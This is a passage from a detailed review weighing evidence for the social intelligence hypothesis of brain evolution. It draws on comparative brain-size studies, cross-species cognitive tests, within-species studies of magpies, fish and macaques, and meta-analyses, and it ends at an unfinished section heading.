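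Fox and colleagues attribute the curve to the kind of relationship each group allows. Members of a mid-sized, cohesive group can recognise one another and interact regularly, so a varied set of social behaviours is most useful to them. To test this, they searched the literature for eight behaviours in each species, including group hunting, alliances and care for others' young, and corrected for how much biologists had studied each species. Larger-brained species had more of these behaviours.

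The pattern is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference in brain size between species that live in mid-sized groups and those that are usually alone just includes zero. Larger-brained species also ate a wider variety of prey, which fits an ecological explanation for brain size.

### Birds and the pair-bond reply

Bird species that live in large flocks do not tend to have large brains. Basava and colleagues note in their review that an early comparison found no association between group size and brain size, and that later ones found the largest relative brains in species with small social groups of about 5 to 30. Results like these led Dunbar and Shultz to shift their emphasis from how many relationships an animal has to how close those relationships are.

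*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* gives the fullest version of the argument. A member of a loose herd can leave when its needs conflict with those of its neighbours. A bonded animal has to stay coordinated with a particular partner, which means anticipating what the partner will do and giving up some of its own preferences. In most birds and mammals, only mates have such a bond. Primates extended it to other members of the group, so each additional companion adds to these demands. This would explain why group size predicts brain size in primates but not in most other animals.

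Hoofed mammals provide some of the best evidence for the argument. Monogamous species have larger brains than promiscuous ones. Because the males do not help raise the young, shared parenting cannot explain the difference, but the need to coordinate with a partner might. Among primates, male marmosets and tamarins do much of the caring for young, yet these species have smaller brains than expected.

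Birds should be a good test of the social brain hypothesis because many species live in pairs. An earlier study by Shultz and Dunbar found larger brains in species with stronger pair bonds. Hardie and Cooney (2022) examined 1,886 species in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*. They counted a species as highly social if partners stay together all year, or if they are faithful and fewer than half of pairs separate between breeding seasons. Social bonding was related to brain size, but in a direction that did not support the hypothesis.

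Chick development was a stronger predictor of brain size. Species whose chicks hatch helpless and grow slowly have larger brains than those whose chicks can soon look after themselves. Helpless chicks often need two parents, so an effect of slow growth could look like an effect of the pair bond in a study that ignores development. The importance of each predictor also varied widely between groups of birds.

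Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large brain size is associated with low extra-pair paternity across bird species*, compared 215 species and found that larger-brained ones had a smaller share of chicks fathered by a male outside the pair. Evidence from birds therefore seems to support the pair-bond reply when pair bonds are measured by fidelity, but seems to contradict it when the measure combines year-round company with low divorce.

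### Mole-rats

African mole-rats are a good test because they differ greatly in social life but little in ecology. All live underground and eat roots and other buried parts of plants. Some species are solitary and attack their neighbours, while others live in families held together by lasting pair bonds. A few are eusocial, meaning that one or a few members breed and the rest stay on as helpers, often for life. If bonds require large brains, the eusocial species should have the largest.

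Relative brain size does not differ between social and solitary African mole-rats, according to Kverková, Bělíková and colleagues (2018) in *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains in eusocial African mole-rats*. The team measured the brains of three solitary, four social and four eusocial species, and estimated the number of neurons by counting stained nuclei in small samples of broken-down brain tissue. The solitary species had significantly more neurons in the forebrain, and species with larger groups had fewer neurons in the cortex. The naked mole-rat, whose colonies can reach 295 members, had the smallest brain and the fewest neurons.

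Solitary mole-rats have more neurons mostly because they have larger bodies, so the results do not show that social life reduces intelligence. Social species tend to live in harsher places, where a small body saves energy. But as their bodies became smaller, their brains shrank roughly in proportion. If family life had strongly favored brainpower, their brains should have shrunk less.

Kverková and colleagues suggest that rivalry between companions selects for large brains, as in the original Machiavellian hypothesis, and that bonding alone does not. Mole-rat families have individual recognition, lifelong bonds and cooperation, but a helper that cannot breed gains little from outwitting its relatives. The researchers infer this indirectly from 11 species. Their view directly challenges Dunbar and Shultz, who regard Machiavellian behaviour more as a consequence of living in large groups than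 as the reason for large brains.

### Reptiles and social insects

Reptiles, a more distant comparison, also don't fit the primate pattern. De Meester and colleagues found larger brains in solitary lizards, snakes and worm lizards than in social ones. *Does the Post-Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?* describes this result as contradicting the social intelligence hypothesis. Relative brain size was also unrelated to habitat complexity, so the findings don't favor the ecological alternative either.

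Some of the largest societies on Earth are colonies of ants, bees and wasps, but a large colony does not necessarily make life harder for each worker. Workers can specialise, and one that performs a single task may need a smaller brain than one that performs them all. Many workers are also sterile, so they have little reason to compete for mates or form alliances against rivals. A colony can also solve problems that no member could solve alone.

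Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, tested whether larger colonies require more capable workers. They compared 11 ant species that eat mainly seeds and live in the grasslands of the southwestern United States. Workers from larger colonies had larger brains, but only because they had larger bodies. Colony size was not related to relative brain size or to the brain's energy use. All 11 species are social, so the study does not compare social insects with solitary ones.

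Results from other insects are mixed. In some ants, species with larger colonies have relatively larger brains, but in certain fungus-growing ants they have relatively smaller ones. Sociality is associated with larger brains in some bees. In one family of wasps, more complex societies are associated with smaller mushroom bodies, the parts of the insect brain specialised for learning and memory.

### Does the pair-bond reply rescue the hypothesis?

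The reply improves the hypothesis and is not merely an excuse for its failures. It gives a reason why living in a herd of thousands might be less demanding than living in a pair, and it makes predictions about animals that the original group-size version could not explain. Dunbar and Shultz also applied it to hoofed mammals, where care of the young could not account for the result.

But the reply also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because the measure of social life now changes with the animal. It is group size in primates, the pair bond in birds and hoofed mammals, and membership of a mid-sized group in whales. Whale brain size peaked at mid-sized groups, which supported the hypothesis, but a steady rise with group size would have supported it too. Either result could also have supported the hypothesis in the bird study of paternity. Chen and colleagues began from the idea that arranging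 matings outside the pair is complicated and could favor a larger brain. They instead found smaller brains where such matings were more common, which fits the pair-bond version.

Defenders can also set aside awkward cases by adding conditions. They could exclude mole-rats and ants because helpers and workers have little to gain by competing. This may be correct, but it narrows the claim that bonds require large brains to cases where the partners' interests conflict. The narrower claim has to be tested separately, on animals other than those that prompted it.

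A good test would measure the bonds directly. *Pair-bond strength is consistent and related to partner responsiveness in a wild corvid*, a study of jackdaws, defines a bond as repeated friendly interactions between individuals that stay close together. Researchers could use the same approach in many species by recording how much time partners spend near each other, how often they groom or preen each other, and how readily one responds to the other's behaviour. These measures would be better than divorce rates, since two birds may reunite each spring only because both return to the same nest site.

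A fair test would require researchers to choose the measure and its scoring before looking at the brain data. They would then compare closely related species that differ in the strength of their bonds but have similar diets, body sizes and development. The pair-bond version predicts that the more strongly bonded species will usually have the larger brain, or at least the larger cerebrum. If not, the hypothesis is wrong for those animals, and researchers should not redefine bonding to rescue it. They could test the narrower claim in the same way by scoring conflict of interest. Comparisons of mole-rats already come close to such a test, and the version without the added condition fails it.

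### What the spread of results implies

No single measure of social life predicts brain size across all these animals, so no simple law holds that more companions, or closer ones, produce larger brains, though a general tendency could still exist. The meta-analysis that Basava and colleagues cite found a positive relationship, which did not differ significantly between studies of primates and studies of other animals, although insects were the only invertebrates included.

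Any general rule linking social life to brain size will probably hold only under certain conditions. Social life may favor larger brains when individuals gain from judging and influencing one another, when they cannot leave the work to specialists, and when their food provides enough energy. There is some evidence for each condition, but biologists proposed them largely to explain results they already had.

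Carnivorans are also evidence against the stronger claim that a lineage must live in groups to evolve a large brain. Bears, small cats and weasels have large brains but do not live in groups, and the same is true of most cephalopods.

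## Cognitive tests compared across species

Brain size is an imperfect measure of intelligence, so some researchers give different species the same problem and compare how well they solve it. These tests can also distinguish between kinds of ability. If group living selected for greater general intelligence, social species should do better even on problems that don't involve companions, such as opening a box. If it selected only for social skills, they should do better only on social problems, such as judging what a rival can see.

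### Self-control in 36 species

The largest comparison used tests of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse that gets in the way of a goal. The most common of these is the cylinder task. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) describes a version for lemurs. An experimenter puts food inside an opaque tube that is open at both ends, and the lemur practises until it goes straight to an open end in four out of five consecutive trials. The experimenter then switches to a transparent tube, so the lemur sees the food directly in front of it but still has to go round to an end to get it. Touching the front of the tube first counts as an error, even if the lemur gets the food afterwards. The score is the percentage of correct first attempts over ten trials.

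In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food in one place and then watches an experimenter move it to another. Searching in the old place counts as an error.

In 2014 Evan MacLean and many collaborators published results on these two tasks for 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. Absolute brain volume best predicted a species' score. Among primates, species that eat a wider variety of foods also scored higher, but group size did not predict scores. This finding favors the ecological hypotheses, at least for this ability.

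Later tests of birds weakened the link with absolute brain size. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that *Corvus* species match great apes on the cylinder task despite having far smaller brains, and *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports a high score for a small songbird. Absolute brain size may predict scores among close relatives but not across groups as distantly related as birds and apes.

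Group size may also be the wrong measure of social life. A chimpanzee, for example, has to adjust to changing company as parties split and merge. *Motor self-regulation in goats (Capra aegagrus hircus) in a detour-reaching task* cites evidence that primates whose groups split and merge more often have better inhibitory control. That evidence includes Amici and colleagues' comparison of seven monkey and ape species. But chimpanzees and bonobos also have large brains, and seven species are too few to tell whether brain size or changing company explains the difference.

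Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, argue that these tasks measure different abilities. They reanalysed the results of MacLean, Amici and others. Across 18 primate species, A-not-B scores varied with group size and with the distance a group travels in a day, but not with the share of fruit in the diet. Cylinder task scores were more closely associated with fruit. Dunbar and Shultz conclude that the cylinder task mainly tests an understanding of physical causes, and that the A-not-B task reflects the self-control that holds a group together when some members want to rest and others want to feed.

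The distinction between the tasks is plausible, but the evidence that one of them is social is weak. Dunbar and Shultz count daily travel as a social measure because longer journeys make it harder for a group to stay together, whereas Bouret and colleagues used it to measure foraging demands. The reanalysis also tested the share of fruit in the diet, while the 2014 finding concerned the variety of foods. Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for shared ancestry, arguing that earlier analyses had found that doing so made no difference. But their sample combined lemurs with monkeys and apes, which generally score higher and often live in larger groups, so the single ancient split between these two lineages could account for much of the pattern.

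Even the claim that the tasks measure different abilities relies on very few species. Dunbar and Shultz calculated ten correlations between tasks or sets of tasks, and only one was significant. But each correlation used four to seven species, so a real relationship could easily have failed to reach significance.

### A locked box for zoo carnivores

A test with no obvious social element is a clearer measure of general problem-solving. Between 2007 and 2009 a team of biologists took steel-mesh boxes to nine North American zoos and offered them to 140 carnivorans from 39 species. Each box contained the animal's favorite food, which it could see and smell. To reach the food, the animal had to slide a bolt sideways so that the door swung open. The team used a box half the size for most species weighing less than 22 kilograms.

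Forty-nine animals (35%) from 23 species opened the box. They got faster with practice, which suggests that they learned how the latch worked rather than simply forcing it. In the table, a relative brain size above zero means a larger brain than body size predicts.

| Family | Animals tested | Opened the box | Average relative brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears | 13 | 69% | 0.20 |
| Raccoons and relatives | 13 | 54% | 0.08 |
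| Weasels and relatives | 17 | 47% | −0.01 |
| Cats | 52 | 29% | −0.09 |
| Hyenas | 7 | 29% | −0.19 |
| Red panda | 4 | 25% | 0.19 |
| Civets and relatives | 4 | 25% | −0.15 |
| Dogs | 25 | 24% | 0.19 |
| Mongooses | 5 | 0% | −0.42 |

Species with larger brains for their body size were more successful at opening the box (p = 0.013), even after the team controlled for ancestry, dexterity and the time each animal spent trying. The relationship is loose, since dogs and bears have similar brain sizes relative to their bodies, but dogs opened the box much less often. Absolute brain size did not predict success, although it did in the 36-species comparison.

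Group size did not predict success either (p = 0.79). Banded mongooses, which live in groups of about 24, did no better than black bears or wolverines, which live alone. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The team also compared all social species with all solitary ones and reported no difference, but that result is uninformative because the model failed to estimate the difference. The interval runs from about −110,000 to +110,000, on a scale where a difference of 5 would be enormous.

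The experiment therefore can't rule out that social life improves problem-solving somewhat. But it shows that animals from solitary species can solve a new mechanical problem, and that bears do so more often than members of the sociable dog family. The mongooses' failure is weaker evidence, because the team tested only five, and wild meerkats, which belong to the same family, have solved new problems in other experiments.

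### Lemurs and jays

Results favor the social intelligence hypothesis more when the problem is social. The lemur experiment by MacLean and colleagues is especially useful because it included both a social and a nonsocial task. They compared six species, from mongoose lemurs, which live in groups of about 3, to ring-tailed lemurs, which live in groups of about 16. In the social task, two people each sat behind a tray of food, and only one could see it. If the lemur approached that person's tray, the person snatched the food away.

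The lemurs chose the safe tray in 67.5% of trials when the other person's back was turned and in 62.1% when that person faced sideways. They chose at random when the only clue was whether a headband covered the person's eyes or mouth. Species that live in larger groups scored higher overall, by about 1.7 percentage points on average for each additional group member. Group size did not predict scores on the cylinder task, and brain size did not predict scores on either task.

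With only six species, the relationship depends heavily on the ring-tailed lemurs, which had the largest groups and the highest score. When MacLean and colleagues left them out, group size still predicted success when a person's back was turned, but not when the person faced sideways. *The lemur baseline* reports that lemurs did as well as monkeys, and better than apes, on a separate set of tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or want. If these tests measure theory of mind well, it does not simply increase with brain size or social complexity.

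Jays offer another comparison between close relatives. An animal that sees A defeat B and B defeat C could conclude that A would defeat C, and so learn its place in a hierarchy without fighting everyone. This reasoning is called transitive inference. To test it, researchers teach animals which item wins in each neighbouring pair of a series, such as A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then offer a new pair, B and D.

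Highly social pinyon jays did better at transitive inference than less social scrub-jays, according to *Transitive inference in cleaner wrasses (Labroides dimidiatus)*. But pinyon jays also store many seeds for the winter and need a good memory for places, which might help them picture a series in order. When the jay researchers added two more species of jays, both social life and feeding habits influenced the results. Similar studies of lemurs did not support a social explanation.

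Paper wasps can perform transitive inference, so the skill requires neither a large brain nor an especially complex society. Macchinizzi, Felisatti and Rugani (2025) point out in *The Social Relevance of Numbers* that two species of paper wasps did equally well, although one lives in more complex groups. Honeybees, whose colonies have fixed roles and no contests for rank, failed. These results fit the idea that the skill evolved for dealing with dominance, possibly in ancestors of both wasp species, but they do not support the idea that more social complexity improves the skill.

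Social life may also change how animals use an ability without determining whether they have it. *Social behavior mediates the use of social and personal information* (McCune, Valente and colleagues, 2022) tested two species of wild jay that eat similar food. Mexican jays live in stable flocks of 5 to 25, while California scrub-jays live in pairs and drive other jays away. The researchers trained a few birds to open one of several doors on a log, then recorded when the others first tried each door.

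The Mexican jays responded most to what other birds did, while the scrub-jays relied more on their own experience. Neither species copied its neighbours. Mexican jays became about 5% less likely to try a new door each time they saw another bird succeed, perhaps to avoid competition. The evidence is weaker for the scrub-jays, because a model without learning explained their behaviour almost as well as some models with learning. McCune and colleagues note that the two species probably had a social ancestor, so scrub-jays may have inherited an ability to learn from others that evolved in a more social species.

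### Tolerant and despotic macaques

Comparing two macaque species can help show whether rivalry or cooperation matters more for social intelligence. Rhesus macaques have strict hierarchies and frequent, intense aggression, while Barbary macaques have flatter hierarchies, more friendly contact and more coalitions. The two species live in groups of similar size and have similar brains. Rhesus macaques should do better on social tests if rivalry is the main cause of social intelligence, as in the Machiavellian hypothesis, and Barbary macaques should do better if cooperation is.

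In *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025) gave 60 male rhesus and 40 male Barbary macaques three social tests. In the first, a person looked up or down, and the researchers recorded whether the monkey looked up too. In the second, a person watched fruit move into one of two boxes, then reached into either that box or the empty one. In the third, a person reached for one object, then later reached for either the same object in a new place or a different object. Monkeys tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so a longer look when the person reached into the empty box would suggest that the monkey had kept track of what the person knew.

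Rhesus and Barbary macaques responded similarly on each test. Together, they looked longer when the person reached into the wrong box (4.0 seconds) than into the right one (2.9 seconds). The result for goals was much weaker, and neither species showed a significant effect when the researchers analysed it alone. The species differed in temperament, with 41% of the rhesus macaques approaching an unfamiliar toy, compared with 8% of the Barbary macaques. Boldness did not predict success on the social tests.

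Barbary macaques were more likely than the other species to pass all three tests (35% against 12%), which could favor the cooperative account. But a monkey passed a test if it scored above zero, and on the two looking tests a monkey looking at random would do so about half the time. The overall comparison of test scores showed no difference between the species. Schwob and colleagues suggest that despotic and tolerant societies may both favor the same skills, which help monkeys outwit rivals in despotic societies and get along with companions in tolerant ones. Since both species live in large groups, the experiment can't show whether a solitary species would lack these skills.

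### What the tests measure

An animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. It may not be hungry, may fear the apparatus, or may have paws that can't work a latch. An animal that has never seen clear plastic may bump into the cylinder because it doesn't realize there is a wall. The lemurs' cylinder scores rose from 45% in the first half of the trials to 65% in the second, so part of the score probably reflects how quickly they learned about the cylinder. Many social tests also use people as competitors or demonstrators, which may favor species that find humans easier to read.

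The inhibition tasks also often lack validity and reliability, so they may not measure the intended ability or give consistent results. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025) found this for common tasks in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review of 143 papers. Scores on different tasks often disagree, yet studies of how inhibitory control evolved often use only one task. *The comparative science of “self-control”* argues that the 36-species study reveals little about the evolution of self-control. In the strict sense, self-control means giving up something desirable for something better, such as a larger reward later, whereas the cylinder task only requires an animal to redirect its reach.

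These objections seriously weaken any ranking of distantly related species, such as ravens and apes. They are less of a problem for the finding that relative brain size predicts success with the zoo box, because the biologists controlled for dexterity and effort and offered each animal food it liked. They are also less of a problem for the lemur result, since a species that was more motivated or more comfortable with people should have done better on both tasks, but ruffed lemurs scored lowest on the social task and highest on the cylinder task.

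The lemur results suggest that social life can sharpen particular social skills without raising general intelligence. If that were true of all animals, the social intelligence hypothesis would not explain tool use and other technical problem-solving. But tool use and innovation tend to occur in the same primate species as deception and social learning, which points to a general ability. Both patterns could hold if group living first favored narrow skills and only some lineages, such as apes, developed them into something broader. Among the lemurs and macaques tested, individuals that did well on one task were no more likely to do well on another, but each animal had so few trials that chance could have hidden a real connection.

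Comparisons between species also can't separate inherited differences from the effects of upbringing. The Duke Lemur Center in North Carolina, where MacLean and colleagues worked, keeps its animals in groups typical of their species when possible, so the ring-tailed lemurs may have been better at judging their competitors because they had grown up with more companions.

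## Differences between groups of the same species

Comparing animals of the same species avoids many of the problems of comparing different species. A magpie that lives with 3 others has the same ancestry, senses and beak as one that lives with 11, so a test that is fair to one should be fair to the other. If birds from larger groups solve problems better, differences in ancestry or anatomy are unlikely to be the reason.

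The disadvantage of comparing animals within a species is that the social intelligence hypothesis is about evolution, while animals in one population may differ only because they grew up in different company. Biologists call this plasticity, the ability of the same genes to produce different brains or behaviour in different surroundings. Desert locusts, for example, can develop into a solitary or a swarming form, and the swarming form has the larger brain. A 2018 review by Ashton and colleagues lists 22 studies, including work on these locusts, as examples of how company affects brains or learning within a species. Nineteen found a positive effect, but only one, on Australian magpies, tested wild animals.

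### Magpies in Western Australia

Western Australian magpies live in stable groups that defend a territory and raise young together. Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, tested 56 wild adults from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds in the suburbs of Perth. Each bird worked for cheese on four tasks: the cylinder task, learning which of two shades of blue marked the lid over the food, learning the opposite rule the next day, and remembering which of eight covered wells held food.

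Magpies from larger groups did better on all four tasks, and group size was the strongest predictor of each score. Birds that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, so a single combined score accounted for 64.6% of the variation. When the team repeated the tasks two weeks later with equipment that looked different, the birds scored much as they had before (consistency of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect).

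The team also tested young magpies 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest. Group size did not predict the combined score at 100 days but strongly predicted it at 200 and 300 days. This suggests that the ability develops as young birds live with others, although the test included only 15 birds at 200 days and 10 at 300. Among 22 adult females, those with higher scores hatched more clutches, fledged more chicks and had more chicks that survived to independence. Group size did not explain this difference.

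Group size predicted the magpies' success on tasks that involved no companion, whereas among the lemurs at Duke it predicted success on a social task but not on the cylinder task. If group living improves learning, memory and self-control in general, it could help to explain much more of intelligence than if it improved only the ability to judge rivals.

In *Smarter through group living?* (2018), the neuroscientist Tom Smulders suggests hunger as a simpler explanation. Every task offered food, so birds from larger groups may have been hungrier and more focused, either because they faced more competition for food or because large groups form where food is scarce. Hunger could also explain why the difference appeared only as the young birds grew older, since their parents had stopped feeding them. It could explain the breeding results too, if hungrier mothers collect more food for their chicks.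 Mothers with higher scores did tend to bring more food, but the relationship was not quite statistically significant in a sample of 11 (p = 0.09).

Ashton and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Foraging efficiency, body size and willingness to approach the equipment did not predict adults' scores. Hunger is also a poor explanation for the cylinder result, because a hungry bird should find it harder to resist pecking straight at the food. But those three measures reflect motivation only indirectly. A direct measure, such as how much a bird eats when food is unlimited, would have been more convincing.

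### Aggression and outsiders

Group size does not show which part of social life matters, so Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, spent 765 hours recording how the birds treated one another and compared the records with scores on the colour-learning task. Their main analysis covered 82 tests on 47 birds. Magpies that often received aggression during the breeding season learned faster, perhaps because they had more need to recognise the signs of an attack. But magpies that had aggressive interactions with more of their companions learned more slowly.

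The second result does not fit well with the idea that intelligence depends on the number of relationships an animal has to manage. By contrast, *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* reports that at 300 days, fledglings that received aggression from more group members had higher scores. The two studies counted opponents differently, since the adult measure included attacks the bird started, but the effect of having more opponents is still not settled.

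The link with group size was also weaker in the newer work. Group size was not among the best predictors of adults' scores in the main analysis, and it was significant only among 33 birds whose groups had been stable for four years (p = 0.04). Each additional group member was associated with about 7% fewer trials to learn the task. Restricting the analysis to these birds was reasonable because several groups had recently split, and a bird's current group might not be the one that shaped it. In fledglings, group size predicted scores at 300 days but not at 200, although it had predicted scores at 200 days in the original study. Adults' scores in 2020 were not consistent between the breeding and non-breeding seasons, so the test may partly measure a bird's current condition.

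Dealing with outsiders may be demanding too. An earlier comparison of 104 primate species found larger brains where home ranges overlapped more, which is a rough measure of conflict between groups. In *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026) observed 89 adult magpies for about 428 hours and found that encounters with other groups or other species did not predict scores on any of four food tasks. However, the more often birds met other groups, the more their responses to recordings of one intruder differed from their responses to recordings of three. As with the lemurs, social experience may have improved only a particular skill.

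### Crowded and scattered fish

*Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) compared two populations of *Neolamprologus brevis*, a small cichlid fish that shelters in snail shells on the floor of Lake Tanganyika. At one site, shells cover the lake floor and the fish live close together. At the other, 14 kilometres away, shells typically lie more than 10 metres apart and most of the fish live in breeding pairs.

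Ma and colleagues filmed 17 fish. Those at the crowded site had about 5.9 neighbours within half a metre, compared with 0.9 at the scattered site, and interacted about seven times as often. The team then measured the brains of 19 other fish from the crowded site and 24 from the scattered site. For fish of average weight, brains were 17.1% larger at the crowded site. The telencephalon, a part of the forebrain involved in social decisions, was also larger relative to the rest of the brain. The two populations fed at similar rates, so food intake is unlikely to explain the difference.

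The 43 brains are strong evidence that the populations differ, but they allow only one comparison between a crowded site and a scattered one. Any other difference between the sites, such as the number of predators, could have produced the same result. If brain size varied between sites for reasons unrelated to crowding, the crowded site would still have the larger brains half the time. Five separate pairs of sites would be much more informative, because the crowded site would have the larger brains in all five only about 3% of the time by chance.

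The result also fits some versions of the hypothesis better than others. Fish at the crowded site had many neighbours but did not form stable groups, while most fish at the scattered site shared a shell with a mate. If lasting bonds are more demanding than casual encounters, as Dunbar and Shultz argue, one might expect the paired fish to have the larger brains.

### Macaques in small groups and large ones

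Captive monkeys provide better evidence about cause because they do not choose how many companions they have. In 2011 the neuroscientist Jérôme Sallet and his colleagues reported on rhesus macaques that lived in networks of one to seven animals. The size of each network depended on the needs of other experiments, as the same team explained in *A Neural Circuit Covarying with Social Hierarchy in Macaques* (2014). Monkeys with more companions had more grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cells, in parts of the temporal lobe and prefrontal cortex.

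Larger brain regions are therefore unlikely to have led the monkeys to acquire more companions. But larger groups also tend to have longer hierarchies, and *Status and the Brain* (2014) asks whether the brain was responding to the number of companions or to the struggle for rank. The 2014 follow-up found no significant correlation between rank and network size, which helps to separate the two. All the groups were also smaller than those in the wild, so the difference in the brain could reflect the harm of having too few companions as much as the benefit of having more.

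*Social connections predict brain structure in a multidimensional free-ranging primate society* reports a similar pattern in rhesus macaques. Adults with more social partners had a larger region in the same part of the temporal lobe. Part of the insula, an area implicated in empathy, was also larger. Social status did not predict brain structure. These monkeys could choose their partners, though, so animals with certain brains may have made more friends.

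Larger brain regions do not necessarily mean better performance. Kaigaishi and Yamamoto (2024), in *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control*, gave free-ranging Japanese macaques four tasks about objects and quantities, two about reading people's gestures or gaze, and two about self-control. They also mapped who groomed whom among 218 adults and calculated five measures of each monkey's social position.

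Only one measure predicted performance, and only on the cylinder task. The measure, eigenvector centrality, is high for a monkey whose grooming partners are themselves well connected. Each monkey's score is proportional to the sum of its partners' scores, weighted by how often it grooms with them:

c(i) = (1/λ) × Σ w(i,j) × c(j),

where c(i) is the score of monkey i, w(i,j) is how often i and j groom, and λ is a constant for the whole network. The simple number of partners predicted nothing.

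Kaigaishi and Yamamoto predicted that social position would be linked to both the social and the self-control tasks, but they found no link with the social ones. Those tasks may have been too hard to reveal differences, since the monkeys chose correctly in only 56% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. With five measures and eight tasks, there are also 40 possible links, of which about two would look significant by chance. The cylinder result is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared in separate analyses of males and females. Kaigaishi and Yamamoto suggest that self-control helps a monkey reach a central position, which would reverse the direction of cause.

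The result also conflicts with Dunbar and Shultz's view that the A-not-B task measures social self-control and the cylinder task does not. In the Japanese macaques, only performance on the cylinder task was related to social life. But this is weak evidence against their view, because the macaques did no better than chance on the A-not-B task.

### Raising animals alone

Researchers can directly test whether company affects intelligence by raising some animals with it and others without it. *Does the Post‐Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?* reports an experiment in which 7 tokay geckos grew up alone and 13 with their parents, some also with siblings. After six months the researchers moved the family-raised geckos into individual tanks, and a month later they began testing both groups. In the learning test, a gecko had to touch a card to receive a cricket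 hidden behind it.

The two groups learned equally well on average. Scores varied more among the family-raised geckos, and a few of them did far better than all the other geckos. One group had only seven geckos, so the experiment could reliably detect only a very large average difference. Among other lizards, tree skinks learned equally well whether they grew up alone or with a companion, but young White's skinks did better on a learning task if they grew up with their mother.

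Isolation is also an imperfect test of the social intelligence hypothesis. Ashton and colleagues warn in their review that isolation is probably very stressful for social animals, so poor performance may reflect stress. Research on apes and children deprived of company has the same problem. Comparing small groups with larger ones largely avoids it, as long as the small groups are within the normal range for the species.

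### From development to evolution

Even a proven effect of company on development would not show that social life drove the evolution of intelligence. Natural selection requires that more capable animals leave more offspring, which *Linking social attention to reproductive state and future reproduction in female monkeys* describes as a key prediction of the hypothesis. The offspring must also inherit some of the advantage. Biologists summarise this in the breeder's equation,

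R = h² × S,

where S is how far the animals that reproduce exceed the population average, h² is the heritability of the trait (the share of its variation that comes from genes passed on to offspring), and R is the resulting change in the next generation. If h² is zero, R is also zero, however strongly selection favors the trait.

The breeding results suggest that S is positive in magpies, but there is little sign of heritability. The University of Western Australia's *Social smarts trump genetics when it comes to cluey magpies* (2024) summarised a study in which a mother's ability did not predict her offspring's, while the size of the group they grew up in did. Heritability could still be above zero. A mother passes on only half of her genes, so the expected slope between her score and her offspring's is half the heritability. With a heritability of 0.3, the slope would be only 0.15, which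 is hard to detect in a small sample.

Weak inheritance strengthens the case for plasticity, and so does the magpies' mating behaviour. More than 82% of chicks have a father from outside the group, which mixes genes between groups, so inherited differences are unlikely to explain why large groups have better learners. The cichlid results are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues chose populations far enough apart to make interbreeding unlikely, so the fish's brains could differ because of genes, upbringing or both. Raising young from both populations in the same conditions would help to separate these possibilities.

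Plasticity could still contribute to evolution. If life in large groups favors animals that learn the most from company, selection could strengthen the capacity to respond to it. After many generations, the species might be more intelligent in groups of any size. Ashton and colleagues raise this possibility in their review but leave it open. There is some reason for caution, because effects within species do not always appear between species. Loyant and colleagues note that spotted hyenas, like magpies, do better on the cylinder task when raised in larger groups, but lemur species that live in larger groups do not.

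Developmental studies also have little bearing on whether intelligence requires social life. A gecko that learns well after growing up alone still has a brain inherited from social ancestors. A magpie that needs company to develop its full ability belongs to a species that evolved to grow up in company. A solitary species might develop the same ability in other ways.

### What 103 studies show together

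The positive average that Basava and colleagues cite comes from *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024). The paper combined 584 effect sizes, standard measures of how strongly two things are related, from 103 studies of animals in 17 taxonomic orders. Its four meta-analyses supported the hypothesis in comparisons between and within species and in developmental studies. The strength of the relationship did not differ significantly between brain measurements and cognitive tests, between measures of social life, between kinds of animal, or between captivity and the wild.

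This is the best evidence that the relationship is not just a chance result from a few famous studies. But finding no significant difference between animal groups does not show that the relationship is the same in all of them. Most of the research is on primates, rodents and songbirds, so the average is a poor guide to reptiles or octopuses.

The average effect can also be positive when many studies have true effects that are zero or negative. A typical meta-analysis treats each result as the sum of three parts, y = μ + u + e, where μ is the average effect, u is the difference between that study's true effect and the average, and e is sampling error. Statisticians call the variation in u heterogeneity. If the average correlation were 0.2 and true correlations varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.2, about one in six would be negative, even if every study were large enough to measure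 its own effect perfectly. Mole-rats and solitary lizards could therefore be real exceptions to a tendency that holds on average.

Publication bias could make the average too high. Studies of animal cognition often use small samples and rarely report null results, according to a preprint by Ayumi Mizuno and others on 28 meta-analytical papers. With 20 animals, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.2 and journals published only significant positive results, every published estimate would be at least twice the true value. Meta-analysts can look for signs of this bias, such as larger effects in small studies than in big ones, but they cannot fully recover unpublished results.

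The studies of primate brains found null results partly because they addressed a different question. Speechley and colleagues asked whether social life and cognition tend to go together. DeCasien's and Powell's teams asked whether group size still predicts brain size after accounting for diet or home range. Both answers can be correct if social species also tend to have richer diets or range more widely. The disagreement is less likely to come from brain size being a poor measure of intelligence, because the meta-analyses found similar support from brain measurements and cognitive tests. The pooled evidence therefore makes a general link between social life and cognition more credible, but it does not show that social life matters more than food.

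## Intelligent animals that live mostly alone

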